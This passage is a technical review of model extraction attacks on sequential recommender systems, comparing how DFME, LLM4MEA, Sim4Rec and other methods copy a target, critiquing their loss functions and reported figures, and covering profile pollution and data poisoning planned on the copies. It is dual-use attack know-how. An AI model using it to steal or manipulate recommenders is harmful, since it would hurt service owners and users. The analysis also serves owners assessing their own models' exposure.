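Very little of the improvement comes from the paper's other novelty, an extra training term called the bidirectional repair loss. The copies trained without it scored at most half a point lower.

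The few-shot method always beat random sequences and DFME on Agreement but not always on the accuracy measures, although the few-shot paper says it beats both "totally". When a SASRec copied a SASRec on Beauty, random sequences gave an NDCG@10 of 0.304 and the few-shot method gave 0.252, compared with the target's 0.314. Random sequences also gave higher Recall@10 than the few-shot method in three cases, though two of those differences were half a point or less.

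On Beauty with SASRec, random sequences produced a more accurate copy, but the few-shot method's copy matched the target more closely, sharing 37% of its top ten recommendations instead of 21%. However, 0.252 is a low score even for the older method, since Yue and colleagues reported 0.347 for DFME in the same case, slightly above their target's 0.344.

Another strange result is that the same copy matched the target's first recommendation for 67.6% of users but shared fewer than four of the top ten. For NARM and BERT4Rec on Beauty, Agreement@10 was well above Agreement@1, as is usual. A copy could be good at matching first place and bad at matching the next nine, but I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

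### One percent does nearly as well

The paper also varied the size of the sample. These are NARM's Agreement@10 figures, apparently without the repair loss:

| Real data | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DFME) | 74.0% | 69.8% | 41.0% |
| 1% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 61.8% |
| 5% | 74.6% | 76.1% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 64.8% |

On Steam and Beauty, about 90% of the improvement came from the first 1% of the real data. For Beauty, that is about 400 customers and 3,500 reviews. On MovieLens, there was hardly any improvement at all.

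According to the paper, even 1% of the data brings a substantial improvement, but this depends on the model. With that amount, SASRec and BERT4Rec did no better than DFME on Steam, and BERT4Rec did about a point worse on MovieLens.

At face value, the NARM results mean that a leak of 400 customer histories would help an adversary almost as much as a leak of 4,000. But 3,500 reviews can cover at most 6% of Beauty's products, so it is odd that so little data adds 21 points and ten times as much adds only three more.

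### Real data or random items?

The few-shot method changes DFME by using real data and by mixing in random items from the catalogue. No reported experiment separates the effects of these two changes, but the scores for the two modules give some indication of each one's effect.

The paper labels these scores "Auc", which normally means the chance that a model scores a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Beauty, the sampler scored between 0.53 and 0.56, so it had learned almost nothing about which listed product a customer would pick. For NARM, it did slightly better with 1% of the data than with 10%. The second module scored between 0.70 and 0.81. On Beauty, therefore, the real data mostly helped the method learn when to insert a random product.

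That probably happened often, though the paper doesn't report the rate. The NARM target ranks a customer's next product in the top tenth of the catalogue only about half the time, so at least half of such choices should fall outside its top 100, although the target may predict this sample better because it comes from its own training data. If half the items in the made-up histories were random, 5,000 sequences would contain 125,000 random draws, enough to cover about 90% of Beauty's products.

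LLM4MEA uses random sequences to get this coverage, and they raised its NARM copy on Beauty from 40.0% to 63.9% without any real data. The few-shot method's improvement over DFME is almost identical, from 41.0% to 65.1%. The two comparisons use different targets and training, so this is circumstantial evidence, but it suggests that random items could explain most of the few-shot method's gain.

SASRec doesn't fit this explanation well. Random sequences improved LLM4MEA's SASRec copy on Beauty by about ten points, while the few-shot method gained only one point over DFME. SASRec doesn't fit the real-data explanation either, because the adversary's sample was the same size for SASRec as for NARM.

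The Steam results don't settle the question, because a module that guesses still inserts random games. The sampler did better on Steam, at 0.60 to 0.67, and the second module was close to guessing, at 0.51 to 0.57.

A simple control would settle much of this. It would replace the second module with a random choice that picks the catalogue just as often as the module does, and draw listed items uniformly, as DFME does. If NARM still reached about 60% on Beauty, the real data would account only for the rest. Owners should run this test on their own model before concluding that a small data leak makes extraction much easier.

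Later papers haven't filled the gap, since neither Zhang, Li and colleagues nor the *LLM4MEA* researchers included the few-shot method in their comparisons.

### Adding real histories to the made-up ones

*LLM4MEA* tests a "data-limited" setting, in which the adversary has short real histories from a few users. The paper doesn't report how many users. These histories seem to take up part of the 5,000-sequence budget, so the copy learns from the target's lists for both real and invented users.

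Averaged over three models and three datasets, the Agreement@10 figures are:

| Method | No real data | Some real data |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 56.5% | 65.1% |
| Language model only | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| Language model and random sequences (LLM4MEA) | 69.7% | 69.5% |

Real histories helped the two methods that don't use random sequences but made no difference, on average, to the one that does. This is probably because real histories and random sequences both add items that the target's lists leave out. DFME improved most where those lists had given it the worst results. Its copy of BERT4Rec on Beauty rose from 24.4% to 61.4%, while two of its three copies on Steam became slightly worse.

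In the table, LLM4MEA without real data also averaged 4.6 points more than DFME with real data, so an adversary with no customer data can do better than one who has some. Keeping customer histories private may therefore protect the recommender itself less than its owner would hope, though it is still worthwhile for other reasons.

On Beauty, adding real data lowered the full method's score by 5 to 9 points for every model. *LLM4MEA* suggests that the random sequences displaced some of the real ones, which would explain a smaller gain but not a loss. With real data, a version that didn't shuffle the lists before showing them to the language model scored 5 to 8 points higher on Beauty than the full method, although shuffling had helped in all three Beauty cases without real data. The loss may therefore come from chance or from some unreported difference in how the researchers mixed the sequences,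 so it doesn't establish that real histories are harmful.

### Borrowing a competitor's customers

Zhu and colleagues use the real data to train the copy. Their adversary's 10% sample contains little information about most items. The competitor's dataset contains more, but a model trained on it alone would not be a copy of the target, because the target was not trained on data from the competitor's customers.

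To combine them, the adversary first trains an auxiliary model on the competitor's data, which gives every item j an embedding qₐ. The copy learns its own embedding q꜀ for the same item. A small attention layer then compares both with the user's profile p and produces two scores, α for the copy's embedding and β for the auxiliary one. The copy uses the weighted average

q = (e^α q꜀ + e^β qₐ) / (e^α + e^β),

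and predicts the user's interest as p · q. If α is 1 and β is 0, the copy's own embedding gets 73% of the weight and the auxiliary one 27%. Because the weights depend on the user, the copy can rely on the competitor's data more for some people than for others.

The copy learns first from the real choices in the sample, then from the lists that the target returns for the same users. The auxiliary embeddings stay fixed throughout, which seems to matter, because a simpler method that used them only as a starting point did badly. Against BPR, a recommender that ignores the order of choices, the simpler method reached 49.0% Agreement on MovieLens without any queries. The attention method reached 62.8%, and leaving out the competitor's data gave 49.9%. Further training on the small sample may have overwritten the information in the starting embeddings.

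Most of the experiments attack recommenders like BPR, but an appendix covers three sequential targets on MovieLens: SASRec, GRU4Rec and STAMP, an attention-based model that gives priority to recent choices. The target returned its top 50 films, and the figures below are for those 50, so they aren't comparable with Agreement@10:

| What the adversary uses | SASRec | STAMP | GRU4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
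| Sample only, no queries | 56.8% | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| Sample and queries | 58.6% | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| Sample, queries and competitor's data | 61.7% | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| DFME with 30 times as many queries | 51.3% | 44.4% | 13.9% |

The competitor's data added 3 to 8 points, a fairly small gain for a setup that strongly favours the adversary. Zhu and colleagues split the viewers into two random halves, trained the target on one and gave the adversary all of the other. The simulated competitor therefore has as many customers as the target, about 3,000, with the same tastes on average. A real competitor might attract younger viewers or sell in another country.

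The competitor doesn't need to have the same catalogue as the target, though. In tests against LMF, another recommender that ignores order, adding the second dataset worked noticeably better than using the sample alone, even when the adversary could use it for only a small share of the target's items. The improvement was larger with more data.

DFME's low scores are weak evidence that real data beat a large query budget. The sample contains about 300 viewers, so 30 times as many queries is about 9,000 if the adversary requests one list per viewer. If Zhu and colleagues count each list as one query, that is enough for only 45 sequences of 200 films, whereas Yue and colleagues used 5,000 sequences. DFME's copy of SASRec also jumped from 6.2% to 49.0% when the budget rose from 20 to 25 times the original, which looks more like a problem in training than a shortage of data.

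Wang, Song and colleagues report that a later data-free attack improves on the sample-and-queries version of Zhu and colleagues' attack by 17.4% when the target is LightGCN, which is not a sequential recommender. The result may not carry over to sequential targets such as SASRec or NARM.

The first two rows of the table may matter most to an owner. Querying the target added less than two points for SASRec and nothing for STAMP and GRU4Rec. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with a non-sequential target on MovieLens, and suggest that the viewing data already contain almost as much information as the lists. An exact tie could also mean the final round of training had no effect. On their sparser version of Steam, where each user has far fewer choices, queries raised Agreement with BPR from 77.7% to 92.8%.

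A SASRec trained on the histories of about 300 viewers, without any queries to the target, shared more than half of the target's top 50 films. Agreement evidently reflects, in part, what any model would learn from similar customers. The figure may also overstate the copy's similarity to the target, because Zhu and colleagues appear to measure Agreement on the same viewers whose histories the adversary holds. Even so, a limit on queries can't prevent this level of copying, because it requires none.

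## Training the copy on ranked lists

After collecting histories and the target's ranked list for each one, the adversary trains a copy on them. The copy gives every item a score, but the lists contain only an order, so the adversary needs a *loss*, a formula that measures how badly the copy's scores fit the target's lists. Training changes the copy's weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

Most extraction studies use the loss function from DFME, the 2021 attack, or a variation on it. The best variation has raised Agreement@10 by about five percentage points on average, and another has raised it by almost nothing. Choosing the wrong architecture for the copy can lower agreement by more than the best variation adds.

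### DFME's loss

Yue and colleagues combine two kinds of comparison. The *ordering part* checks whether each item on the target's list outscores the next one by a set margin. The *inclusion part* checks whether each listed item outscores an item drawn at random from the catalogue, again by a set margin. With k items on the list,

loss = 1/(k − 1) × Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + 1/k × Σ max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂),

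where sᵢ is the copy's score for the item in place i of the target's list, nᵢ is its score for a random item, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the margins. A comparison that meets its margin adds nothing to the loss.

Suppose the target returns A, B, C, in that order. The copy scores them 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, so it has A and B the wrong way round. It scores three random items 0.5, 1.8 and 0.2. The margins are the ones that Yue and colleagues used for MovieLens, 0.75 for ordering and 1.5 for inclusion:

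| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.75 = 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B over C | 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.75 = −0.55 | 0 |
| A over a random item | 0.5 − 2.0 + 1.5 = 0 | 0 |
| B over a random item | 1.8 − 2.3 + 1.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C over a random item | 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.5 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two ordering penalties average 0.525 and the three inclusion penalties average 0.567, so the loss is 1.092.

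To reduce the loss, training raises the scores of A and C and lowers those of the two random items that came too close. It pushes B down because B outscores A, and up because one random item is only 0.5 below B. The downward push is slightly stronger (1/2 compared with 1/3), so B's score falls a little.

The copy learns the target's order, but the size of the gaps between the copy's scores depends largely on the margins. If 100 films each scored exactly 0.75 above the next, the first would outscore the last by about 74 points. The target's own scores may be much closer together, but the copy can't learn that from a list without scores. Yue and colleagues used smaller margins for the other datasets (0.5 and 1.0 for Steam, 0.5 and 0.5 for Beauty).

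The ordering part of the loss also gives every neighbouring pair equal weight. Reversing the first two films adds as much to the loss as reversing the 99th and 100th by the same score difference, although few visitors would scroll down that far.

Early in training, the penalty on neighbouring pairs has no effect on the scores of items in the middle of the list. Suppose items A, B and C, ranked in that order, all score 1.0, and each neighbouring pair adds a penalty of 0.75. Raising B by 0.1 cuts the B–C penalty to 0.65 but increases the A–B penalty to 0.85, so the total stays the same. Only raising A or lowering C reduces it. Training can therefore sort the middle of a long list only after the scores at the ends have started to move apart.

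The inclusion part has a different weakness, because most of its comparisons are easy. Only 100 of Beauty's 54,542 products are on any one list, so a random product is usually far from a plausible recommendation. Training often has the copy rank a relevant shampoo above an unrelated nail file, but rarely has it separate the 100th product from the 101st. The loss also ignores the order of the unlisted items. This fits the earlier finding that a copy can match most of the target's top ten and still misplace products further down.

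*LLM4MEA* uses the same loss as DFME, so its gains over DFME should come from the histories rather than from a better way of learning from the lists.

### The few-shot method's repair loss

The few-shot method adds a second loss, which corrects particular mistakes in the copy's list. Suppose the target ranks *Jaws* 20th but the copy ranks it 33rd. The method searches the copy's list, from place 20 onwards, for a film that the target didn't list. If it finds *Dumbo* in place 22, it adds a penalty unless *Jaws* outscores *Dumbo* by at least 0.5. A similar penalty applies to films that the copy ranks too high, which is why the loss is called *bidirectional repair loss*.

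The results in *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* don't support its claim that this loss "significantly enhances" extraction. For a NARM copy of a NARM target on MovieLens, Agreement@10 was 74.91% without the repair loss and 75.23% with the best weighting tested for the two corrections, a gain of about a third of a percentage point.

Even that gain may be due to chance. The best weights were 0.00001 for films ranked too low and 0.000001 for films ranked too high, so the repair loss was a tiny fraction of the total. When the first weight was zero and the second was 0.00000001, Agreement was still 75.11%. A correction that small should have almost no effect on training, yet that run showed more than half of the best gain. More likely, results vary by a few tenths of a point between training runs.

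The paper also added the repair loss to DFME's self-generated histories. In eight of the nine cases, Agreement@10 rose by 0 to 1.6 points. The exception was BERT4Rec on Beauty, where it rose from 28.5% to 34.1%. But in that case, the copy trained on the few-shot method's histories reached 52.0% both with and without the repair loss, so the repair loss doesn't seem to add anything once the histories are better.

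### A misplaced minus sign

Anyone who tries to reproduce the few-shot method from its formulas will run into a problem. The paper prints its main loss as

−[average of max(0, sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁ + λ₁) + average of max(0, sᵢ − nᵢ + λ₂)].

The score differences are reversed from DFME's, and there is a minus sign in front. For the A, B, C example, the formula gives −3.68. Adding 100 points to the scores of all three listed items would lower this to −103.68. The formula has no minimum, so training would keep inflating the scores forever. It would also ignore the worst ordering mistakes, because a pair adds nothing when the item that should rank higher scores more than 0.75 below the other.

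Deleting the minus sign would make things worse, because training would then reverse the target's order. Moving it inside, onto the score differences, gives DFME's loss, which is almost certainly what the researchers used. Their description in words matches that loss, their margins are the same, and their rerun of DFME gave nearly the same results as the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also give the attacker's loss with DFME's signs when they describe how extraction works.

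The repair loss is harder to reconstruct. For films the copy ranks too low, moving the minus sign inside again gives a sensible formula. For films ranked too high, the printed formula has the same form, so it would push them even higher. Deleting the minus sign would correct this. The paper's worked example doesn't make the intended formula clear, because it uses the label "overestimated" for the partner of a film the copy ranks too low. Since the repair loss has so little effect, a tester can leave it out.

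### Losses without a cut-off

In DFME's loss, a pair stops mattering once it meets its margin. ME-MIA, an attack from 2023 that builds a copy in order to test whether a person's data was used for training, combines this kind of penalty with one that never quite reaches zero. The second kind comes from *Bayesian personalized ranking* (BPR), a standard way of training recommenders. For two items that should score s₁ and s₂ in that order, the penalty is

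−ln [1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))].

A later attack by Zhu and colleagues uses BPR loss to compare neighbouring items on the list and a margin loss to compare listed items with random ones. In the worked example, BPR gives the reversed pair A and B a penalty of 0.85. The correctly ordered pair B and C still adds 0.24, whereas DFME's loss would add nothing. Training with BPR therefore keeps widening gaps that are already correct, though the effect weakens as the gaps grow.

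For Sim4Rec, Wang and colleagues used a loss that considers the whole list together. It treats the copy's scores as the odds of drawing items one by one, and calculates the probability of drawing exactly the target's list in the right order:

P = Π e^sᵢ / (total of e^s over the listed items from i onwards and the random items).

In the example, A has a 25% chance of being drawn first from all six items. With A removed, B has a 46% chance of being drawn next, and C then has a 23% chance against the three random items. Multiplying these gives a 2.7% probability of drawing the target's list in order. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 3.59, and training reduces it by making the target's list more probable.

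This formula doesn't require setting margins by hand, and it compares each item with every item below it instead of only the next item and one random item. It may be a better loss than DFME's, but Wang and colleagues did not test it apart from the rest of Sim4Rec.

### Giving more weight to the top of the list

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that DFME's loss discards useful information by treating all positions alike. People pay most attention to the first few recommendations, so they think the copy should learn a set of weights that declines from the top of the list to the bottom. They give place j a value of α^(j − 1), where α is a *decay* between 0 and 1, and turn the values into weights that add up to one:

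pⱼ = e^(α^(j − 1)/τ) / Σₜ e^(α^(t − 1)/τ).

The *temperature* τ controls how uneven the weights are, with lower temperatures making them more uneven. The copy's scores for the same items go through a similar conversion. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of weights, the measure that *LLM4MEA* uses to compare made-up histories with real ones. Because this alone can disturb the order of neighbouring items, Zhang, Li and colleagues add a pairwise loss of the same form as DFME's:

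total loss = λ × pairwise loss + (1 − λ) × KL divergence.

They illustrate the idea with a list of three items weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their best setting, however, was a decay of 0.97 and a temperature of 0.5, which gives almost equal weights:

| Setting | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration in the paper | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Decay 0.7, temperature 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
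| Decay 0.97, temperature 0.5 (best) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

No values of decay and temperature can produce the weights in the illustration, where the first item has twice the weight of the second and the second has three times the weight of the third. Under the formula, the ratio between consecutive weights gets smaller down the list.

When the decay was varied for a NARM copy on MovieLens, Agreement@10 rose steadily from roughly 69% at 0.7 to 75.7% at 0.97, then slipped slightly. Under the paper's definition, a smaller decay value gives more focus to the top of the list, so the copy did best with only a slight preference for the first few places. The paper interprets this result as confirming that people focus on the top of a list, but it suggests the opposite. At 0.7, the copy did worse than the 74.7% reported for DFME, so a badly chosen decay may be worse than no position weights.

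The weights for a full list of 100 items may explain this. With a decay of 0.97, they fall gradually from 3.3% of the total for the first item to 0.5% for the last. With 0.7, the first item gets 6.5%, but the weights level off so quickly that every item from about the 15th to the 100th gets about 0.9%. Strong decay therefore removes nearly all the differences between positions in the lower part of the list. The top ten items together also get less weight at 0.7 (21%) than at 0.97 (26%).

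The KL part may also help by limiting how far the copy's scores spread, which has nothing to do with human attention. If the copy's scores use the same temperature, the divergence is zero when the first item outscores the hundredth by about 0.95. With DFME's MovieLens margins, the pairwise part is zero only when that gap is at least 74. The two can't both reach zero, so adding the KL part keeps the scores closer together than the margins alone would require. In the worked example, it would mainly lower B and raise C, even though B already correctly outscores C. Training with equal weights for every position would test this explanation. If the copy did nearly as well, the benefit would come from limiting the spread rather than from emphasizing the top.

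### How much position weights help

The position-weighted copies had the highest Agreement@10 in all nine cases that Zhang, Li and colleagues report:

| Dataset and model | DFME | ME-MIA | Position-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 74.7% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 66.2% | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 58.1% | 56.9% | 63.1% |
| Steam, NARM | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.3% |
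| Steam, SASRec | 70.2% | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 60.7% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Beauty, NARM | 38.1% | 36.9% | 46.8% |
| Beauty, SASRec | 42.3% | 42.4% | 43.3% |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 34.2% | 34.5% | 36.2% |

For BERT4Rec on Steam, the 2021 paper reports 66.7% and the new paper reports 60.7%. One of these numbers is probably a typing error, since the other three results for that copy are identical in both papers. If 66.7% is correct, the gain over DFME in this case is 5.4 points instead of 11.4, and the average gain over all nine cases is 4.6 instead of 5.3.

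A bigger problem is that five rows (NARM and SASRec on MovieLens and Steam, and BERT4Rec on Steam) seem to come from the 2021 paper, although the newer study used newly trained targets. For example, the SASRec target on MovieLens has a sampled Recall@10 of 82.7% in the newer study and 81.7% in the 2021 paper. In these five cases, the DFME copy and the position-weighted copy probably imitate different targets.

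In the other four cases, where the researchers seem to have rerun DFME, position weights added 4.2 points on average. The gain over ME-MIA averages 3.2 points across all nine cases. An improvement of three to five points is therefore plausible, but the loss may not account for all of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues also allow different ways of drawing the next item when generating histories, such as favouring the top of the list, and they don't report Agreement separately for the two changes.

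The paper's larger percentages describe its best cases. The reported improvement of more than 20% in Agreement@1 for BERT4Rec holds on MovieLens, where agreement rose from 33.5% to 40.9%, but the improvement over DFME was about 5% on Steam and 4% on Beauty. The reported 23% improvement in Agreement@10 on Beauty applies only to NARM, and the improvement for SASRec was 2%.

ME-MIA's results also suggest that it hardly matters whether the copy is trained with BPR or with DFME's margins. In the four cases where DFME and the other methods seem to have the same targets, ME-MIA averaged 42.7% and DFME 43.2%. ME-MIA's clear lead over DFME on Steam comes from rows where the targets probably differ.

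### Matching the target's architecture

The copy usually comes closest when it has the same architecture as the target. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 queries, using NARM and SASRec as both targets and copies. Averaged over MovieLens, Steam and Beauty, the Agreement@10 figures are:

| Source of histories | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.3% | 24.8% |
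| DFME | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Sim4Rec | 56.0% | 48.8% |

The matching copy was closer in all 18 comparisons behind these averages, though sometimes only slightly. *LLM4MEA* and the few-shot paper also found that matching architectures worked best.

The penalty for a mismatched architecture was 13 points with DFME but only 7 with Sim4Rec. On average, Sim4Rec copies whose architecture differed from the target's were still slightly closer to the target than DFME copies whose architecture matched.

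These tests compare types of network, but a real adversary would also have to guess the network's size. Yue and colleagues list only one configuration for each model, with one recurrent layer for NARM and two transformer layers each for SASRec and BERT4Rec. A copy of the same type as its target therefore probably has the same number of layers. Someone copying a commercial SASRec with far more layers might do worse than these results suggest, even after guessing its type correctly.

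### Is NARM the best copy?

An adversary who doesn't know the target's architecture might start with NARM, which produced the closest copies in 2021. The few-shot paper likewise found it stronger than SASRec and BERT4Rec, especially when the architectures differed. The 1,000-query results are less favourable to NARM:

| Experiment | NARM copies | SASRec copies |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 5,000 sequences | 59.7% | 54.8% |
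| DFME rerun by Wang and colleagues, 1,000 queries | 38.0% | 42.1% |
| Sim4Rec, 1,000 queries | 52.8% | 52.1% |

The 2021 averages include BERT4Rec targets and the others don't, which may explain some of the difference. The main reason is that the rerun's NARM copies of SASRec did very badly, and this version of DFME may have been unusually weak against SASRec. NARM copies of SASRec did much better with Sim4Rec, where NARM and SASRec performed almost equally well as copies.

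In *LLM4MEA*, when the target and copy had the same architecture, SASRec copies averaged 74.6%, compared with 69.8% for NARM and 64.7% for BERT4Rec. Each type of copy imitated a different target, so SASRec may have scored highest because its target was easier to copy, rather than because it is better at copying. Finding out which type copies best would require training every type on the same target's lists.

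NARM's lead is therefore too uncertain for an assessor to test only a NARM copy of their recommender. Even if that copy does badly, a SASRec copy trained on the same lists might do well.

### The case for graph convolutions

Wang, Song and colleagues studied how the copy's architecture affects extraction and found that graph convolutions were the most effective. Their work mainly concerns recommenders that ignore the order of a person's choices.

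A graph convolution treats people and items as points in a network, with a line joining each person to every item they chose. It repeatedly blends each point's embedding with those of its neighbours. Suppose Ana and Ben have both watched *Alien*, but only Ben has watched *Jaws*. After one round, Ben's embedding includes some information about *Jaws*. That information reaches *Alien*'s embedding in the second round and Ana's in the third, so the model can recommend *Jaws* to Ana.

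The DBGRME attack needs no real customer data. A generator makes up interactions, and a graph-based copy learns from them. The design is meant to limit *overfitting*, which happens when a copy matches the target on made-up data but not on real customer data. Overfitting is a particular danger in data-free extraction because the adversary has no real customer data to check the copy against.

As noted earlier, DBGRME improved on Zhu and colleagues' method by 17.4%, which is impressive because that method uses a sample of real data. But the target, LightGCN, is also a graph convolution, so the copy had the same general architecture. Some of the advantage may come from this match, as it did with NARM and SASRec. A clear lead against other types of target would be a stronger argument for graph copies.

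No one appears to have tested a graph-based copy of a sequential recommender. Its main weakness would be that it ignores item order, so it would return the same list for *Psycho* followed by *Alien* as for *Alien* followed by *Psycho*. This would hardly matter for some targets. In the shuffling test from *LLM4MEA*, item order made almost no difference to BERT4Rec on Beauty and Games. It affected NARM and SASRec more, so the copy would get some of their recommendations wrong. Owners could run the same test on their own model before deciding whether a graph-based copy is worth trying.

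## Testing what the copy makes possible

A copy that shares seven of the target's top ten items may or may not be close enough to do harm. One way to find out is to develop a further attack using the copy and test it on the target. Researchers have done this with *profile pollution* and *data poisoning*. In profile pollution, an attacker adds items to one person's history, which immediately changes that person's recommendations. In data poisoning, the attacker creates fake users and waits for the owner to retrain the target on their histories. In a third attack, *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether a person's data were in the training set.

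### How a copy helps with manipulation

Suppose someone wants the target to recommend *Dune* to the viewer who has watched five science fiction films. Without a copy, they can only guess which films to add to the viewer's history. With one, they can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how the copy's prediction would respond to a small change in each number of an added film's embedding. Yue and colleagues use the gradient to adjust the embedding:

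e′ = e − ε × sign(g),

where e is the embedding of the added film, g is the gradient of the copy's error in predicting *Dune*, and ε sets the size of the step. No real film has exactly the embedding e′, so the method takes the ten films with the most similar embeddings, tries each on the copy, and keeps the one that raises *Dune* the most.

This attack needs access that extraction doesn't provide. Yue and colleagues assume the attacker can read the person's history and add to it, for example through malware, but they did not test that step. "Data-free" therefore describes only how the attacker makes the copy.

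The added items can also include the promoted item, though not twice in a row. A service that never recommends items a user has already chosen would probably block this version of the attack.

### Promoting items in 2021

Yue and colleagues added ten films to each MovieLens history and two items to each history on Steam and Beauty, and measured how high the target model ranked the promoted item. On Steam, the item's average NDCG@10 rose from 0.070 to 0.381. On all three datasets, the method beat simpler ones, such as alternating the promoted item with random items.

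They report results separately for the most popular fifth of items, the middle three-fifths and the least popular fifth. Weighting these groups by size gives the averages below, next to each copy's Agreement@10:

| Dataset and model | Agreement@10 | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 74.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 66.2% | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 59.3% | 0.06 | 0.89 |
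| Steam, NARM | 72.2% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Steam, SASRec | 70.2% | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 66.7% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Beauty, NARM | 42.5% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 35.7% | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 29.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Agreement is a poor guide to how much damage an attacker can do with a copy. The three MovieLens copies were equally useful to the attacker, although their Agreement differed by 15 points. On Beauty, the SASRec copy shared little more than a third of the target's top ten, yet the attack worked better there than in any of the Steam cases. SASRec seems easy to manipulate, and a rough copy was enough to do it. An owner would need to run this kind of test before treating a low Agreement score as reassuring.

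The NDCG scores should also be read with care, because Yue and colleagues appear to rank the promoted item against 100 random ones, as they do for Recall. A randomly chosen item would average 0.045 in such a test, close to the scores before the attack, but about 0.001 if ranked against the whole MovieLens catalogue. A game that always finished fifth out of 101 would score 0.39, about the same as the Steam average after the attack. Krichene and Rendle's correction puts that game at roughly 520th in the full catalogue, where hardly anyone would see it. The actual Steam average presumably combines people who would see the game near the top of their list with people who would never see it, and the two groups can't be separated using the score alone.

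### How much of the effect carries over

Yue and colleagues also planned the same attack on the target, as if the attacker had its weights, to separate the quality of the copy from the quality of the attack. With NARM, the attack planned on the copy was 94.8% as effective as the one planned on the target for MovieLens, 66.2% for Steam and 55.6% for Beauty. They attribute the decline to sparser data, which makes the target harder to copy.

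That fits Beauty, but NARM's Agreement@10 was almost as high on Steam as on MovieLens, and its Agreement@1 was higher. The gap between Steam and MovieLens may exist because the attacker added ten films on MovieLens and only two games on Steam, so a poor choice mattered less on MovieLens. The MovieLens scores were also close to the maximum of 1, which may have left the copy little room to fall behind.

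The percentages appear to compare final scores, which include the item's score before the attack. If they refer to NDCG@10, counting only the increase from the attack would lower the Beauty figure from 56% to about 45%.

The 2021 experiments lack a useful control, a model of the same type trained on similar customers' histories without querying the target. The SASRec trained on about 300 viewers' histories, described earlier, shared more than half of its target's top 50 films, so such a model might support a fair amount of manipulation by itself. An assessor could plan the same attack using the target, the copy and this independent model in turn. Only the copy's advantage over the independent model would be due to extraction.

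### Popular items move more easily

Profile pollution worked best for items that were already popular. On Steam, averaged over the three models, NDCG@10 rose from 0.32 to 0.77 for the most popular fifth of games and from 0.01 to 0.36 for the middle group. The least popular fifth reached only 0.06. With NARM on Beauty, the attack did not help the least popular products, whose score fell from 0.002 to 0.001.

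This is good for owners, since the sellers with the most to gain from cheating are presumably those whose products few people see. SASRec is again the exception, because the least popular products on Beauty reached 0.56, the same as the middle group.

The copy may handle rare items badly because they seldom appear in self-generated sequences, or the target may have learned so little about them that no short history would make it recommend them. Comparing the copy with the target separately for each popularity group would show which explanation is right, but Yue and colleagues report that comparison only for all items together.

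### Poisoning the training data

For data poisoning, they created fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. Each fake history alternates between promoted items and items that, according to the copy, are unlikely to lead to them. A target retrained on these histories should learn to recommend the promoted items after almost anything. The results, averaged over the three models, are mostly much weaker than for profile pollution:

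| Dataset | Fake users | NDCG@10 before | After poisoning | After profile pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 60 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.880 |
| Steam | 3,345 | 0.070 | 0.081 | 0.381 |
| Beauty | 402 | 0.066 | 0.240 | 0.324 |

Yue and colleagues explain that they promoted 25 items at once, whereas profile pollution tailors the added items to one person. Poisoning also changes the recommendations for every user, so even a small increase could be worth more to a seller than a large one for a single person.

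Models trained on Beauty were the easiest to poison, even though they were the hardest to copy. Beauty's products have so few real reviews that a few hundred fake users can easily change what the model learns about them. This doesn't explain why poisoning had less effect on Steam than on MovieLens.

Planning the poisoning on the target itself worked about as well as planning it on the copy. Yue and colleagues conclude that their way of generating fake histories may be limiting the attack, and that a closer copy wouldn't help much. Making a model harder to copy may therefore do little to protect it from poisoning. Checking new accounts before retraining on their data is a more direct defense.

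They also report that poisoning helps the least popular items most in relative terms, with gains of over 1,000%, compared with over 300% for the middle group and 31% for the popular group. But the least popular items started close to zero, and their absolute gain was the smallest, at 0.044 compared with 0.080 for popular items. Most of that 0.044 came from the Beauty dataset.

### Making the added items look natural

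A gradient can pick items that make no sense to a person. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of an attack that promotes running headphones by adding a smart speaker to someone's history. Their 2026 method prefers items that people often choose together with the promoted one, such as sports headphones. It scores each candidate j as

S(j) = w₁ × gradient match + w₂ × co-occurrence with the promoted item,

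with weights that add up to one. A data-free adversary would lack the historical logs that this requires, although some shops publish "often bought together" lists that might serve as a substitute. The experiments don't test this.

On MovieLens, promoted items had a hit rate about 2.4% higher than with the strongest rival method. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from the closer copy rather than the co-occurrence data. For BERT4Rec, the position-weighted loss alone raised the success rate from 0.817 to 0.837, while the co-occurrence data alone raised it to 0.819. The same loss had improved that copy's Agreement@10 by five points, so in this case a closer copy made the attack slightly more effective.

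The paper also reports success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 "in black-box scenarios". In the labels it adopts from the 2021 study, "BlackBox" means planning the attack on the target itself. If the term means the same here, the rates show what an attacker could do with the real weights rather than with a copy.

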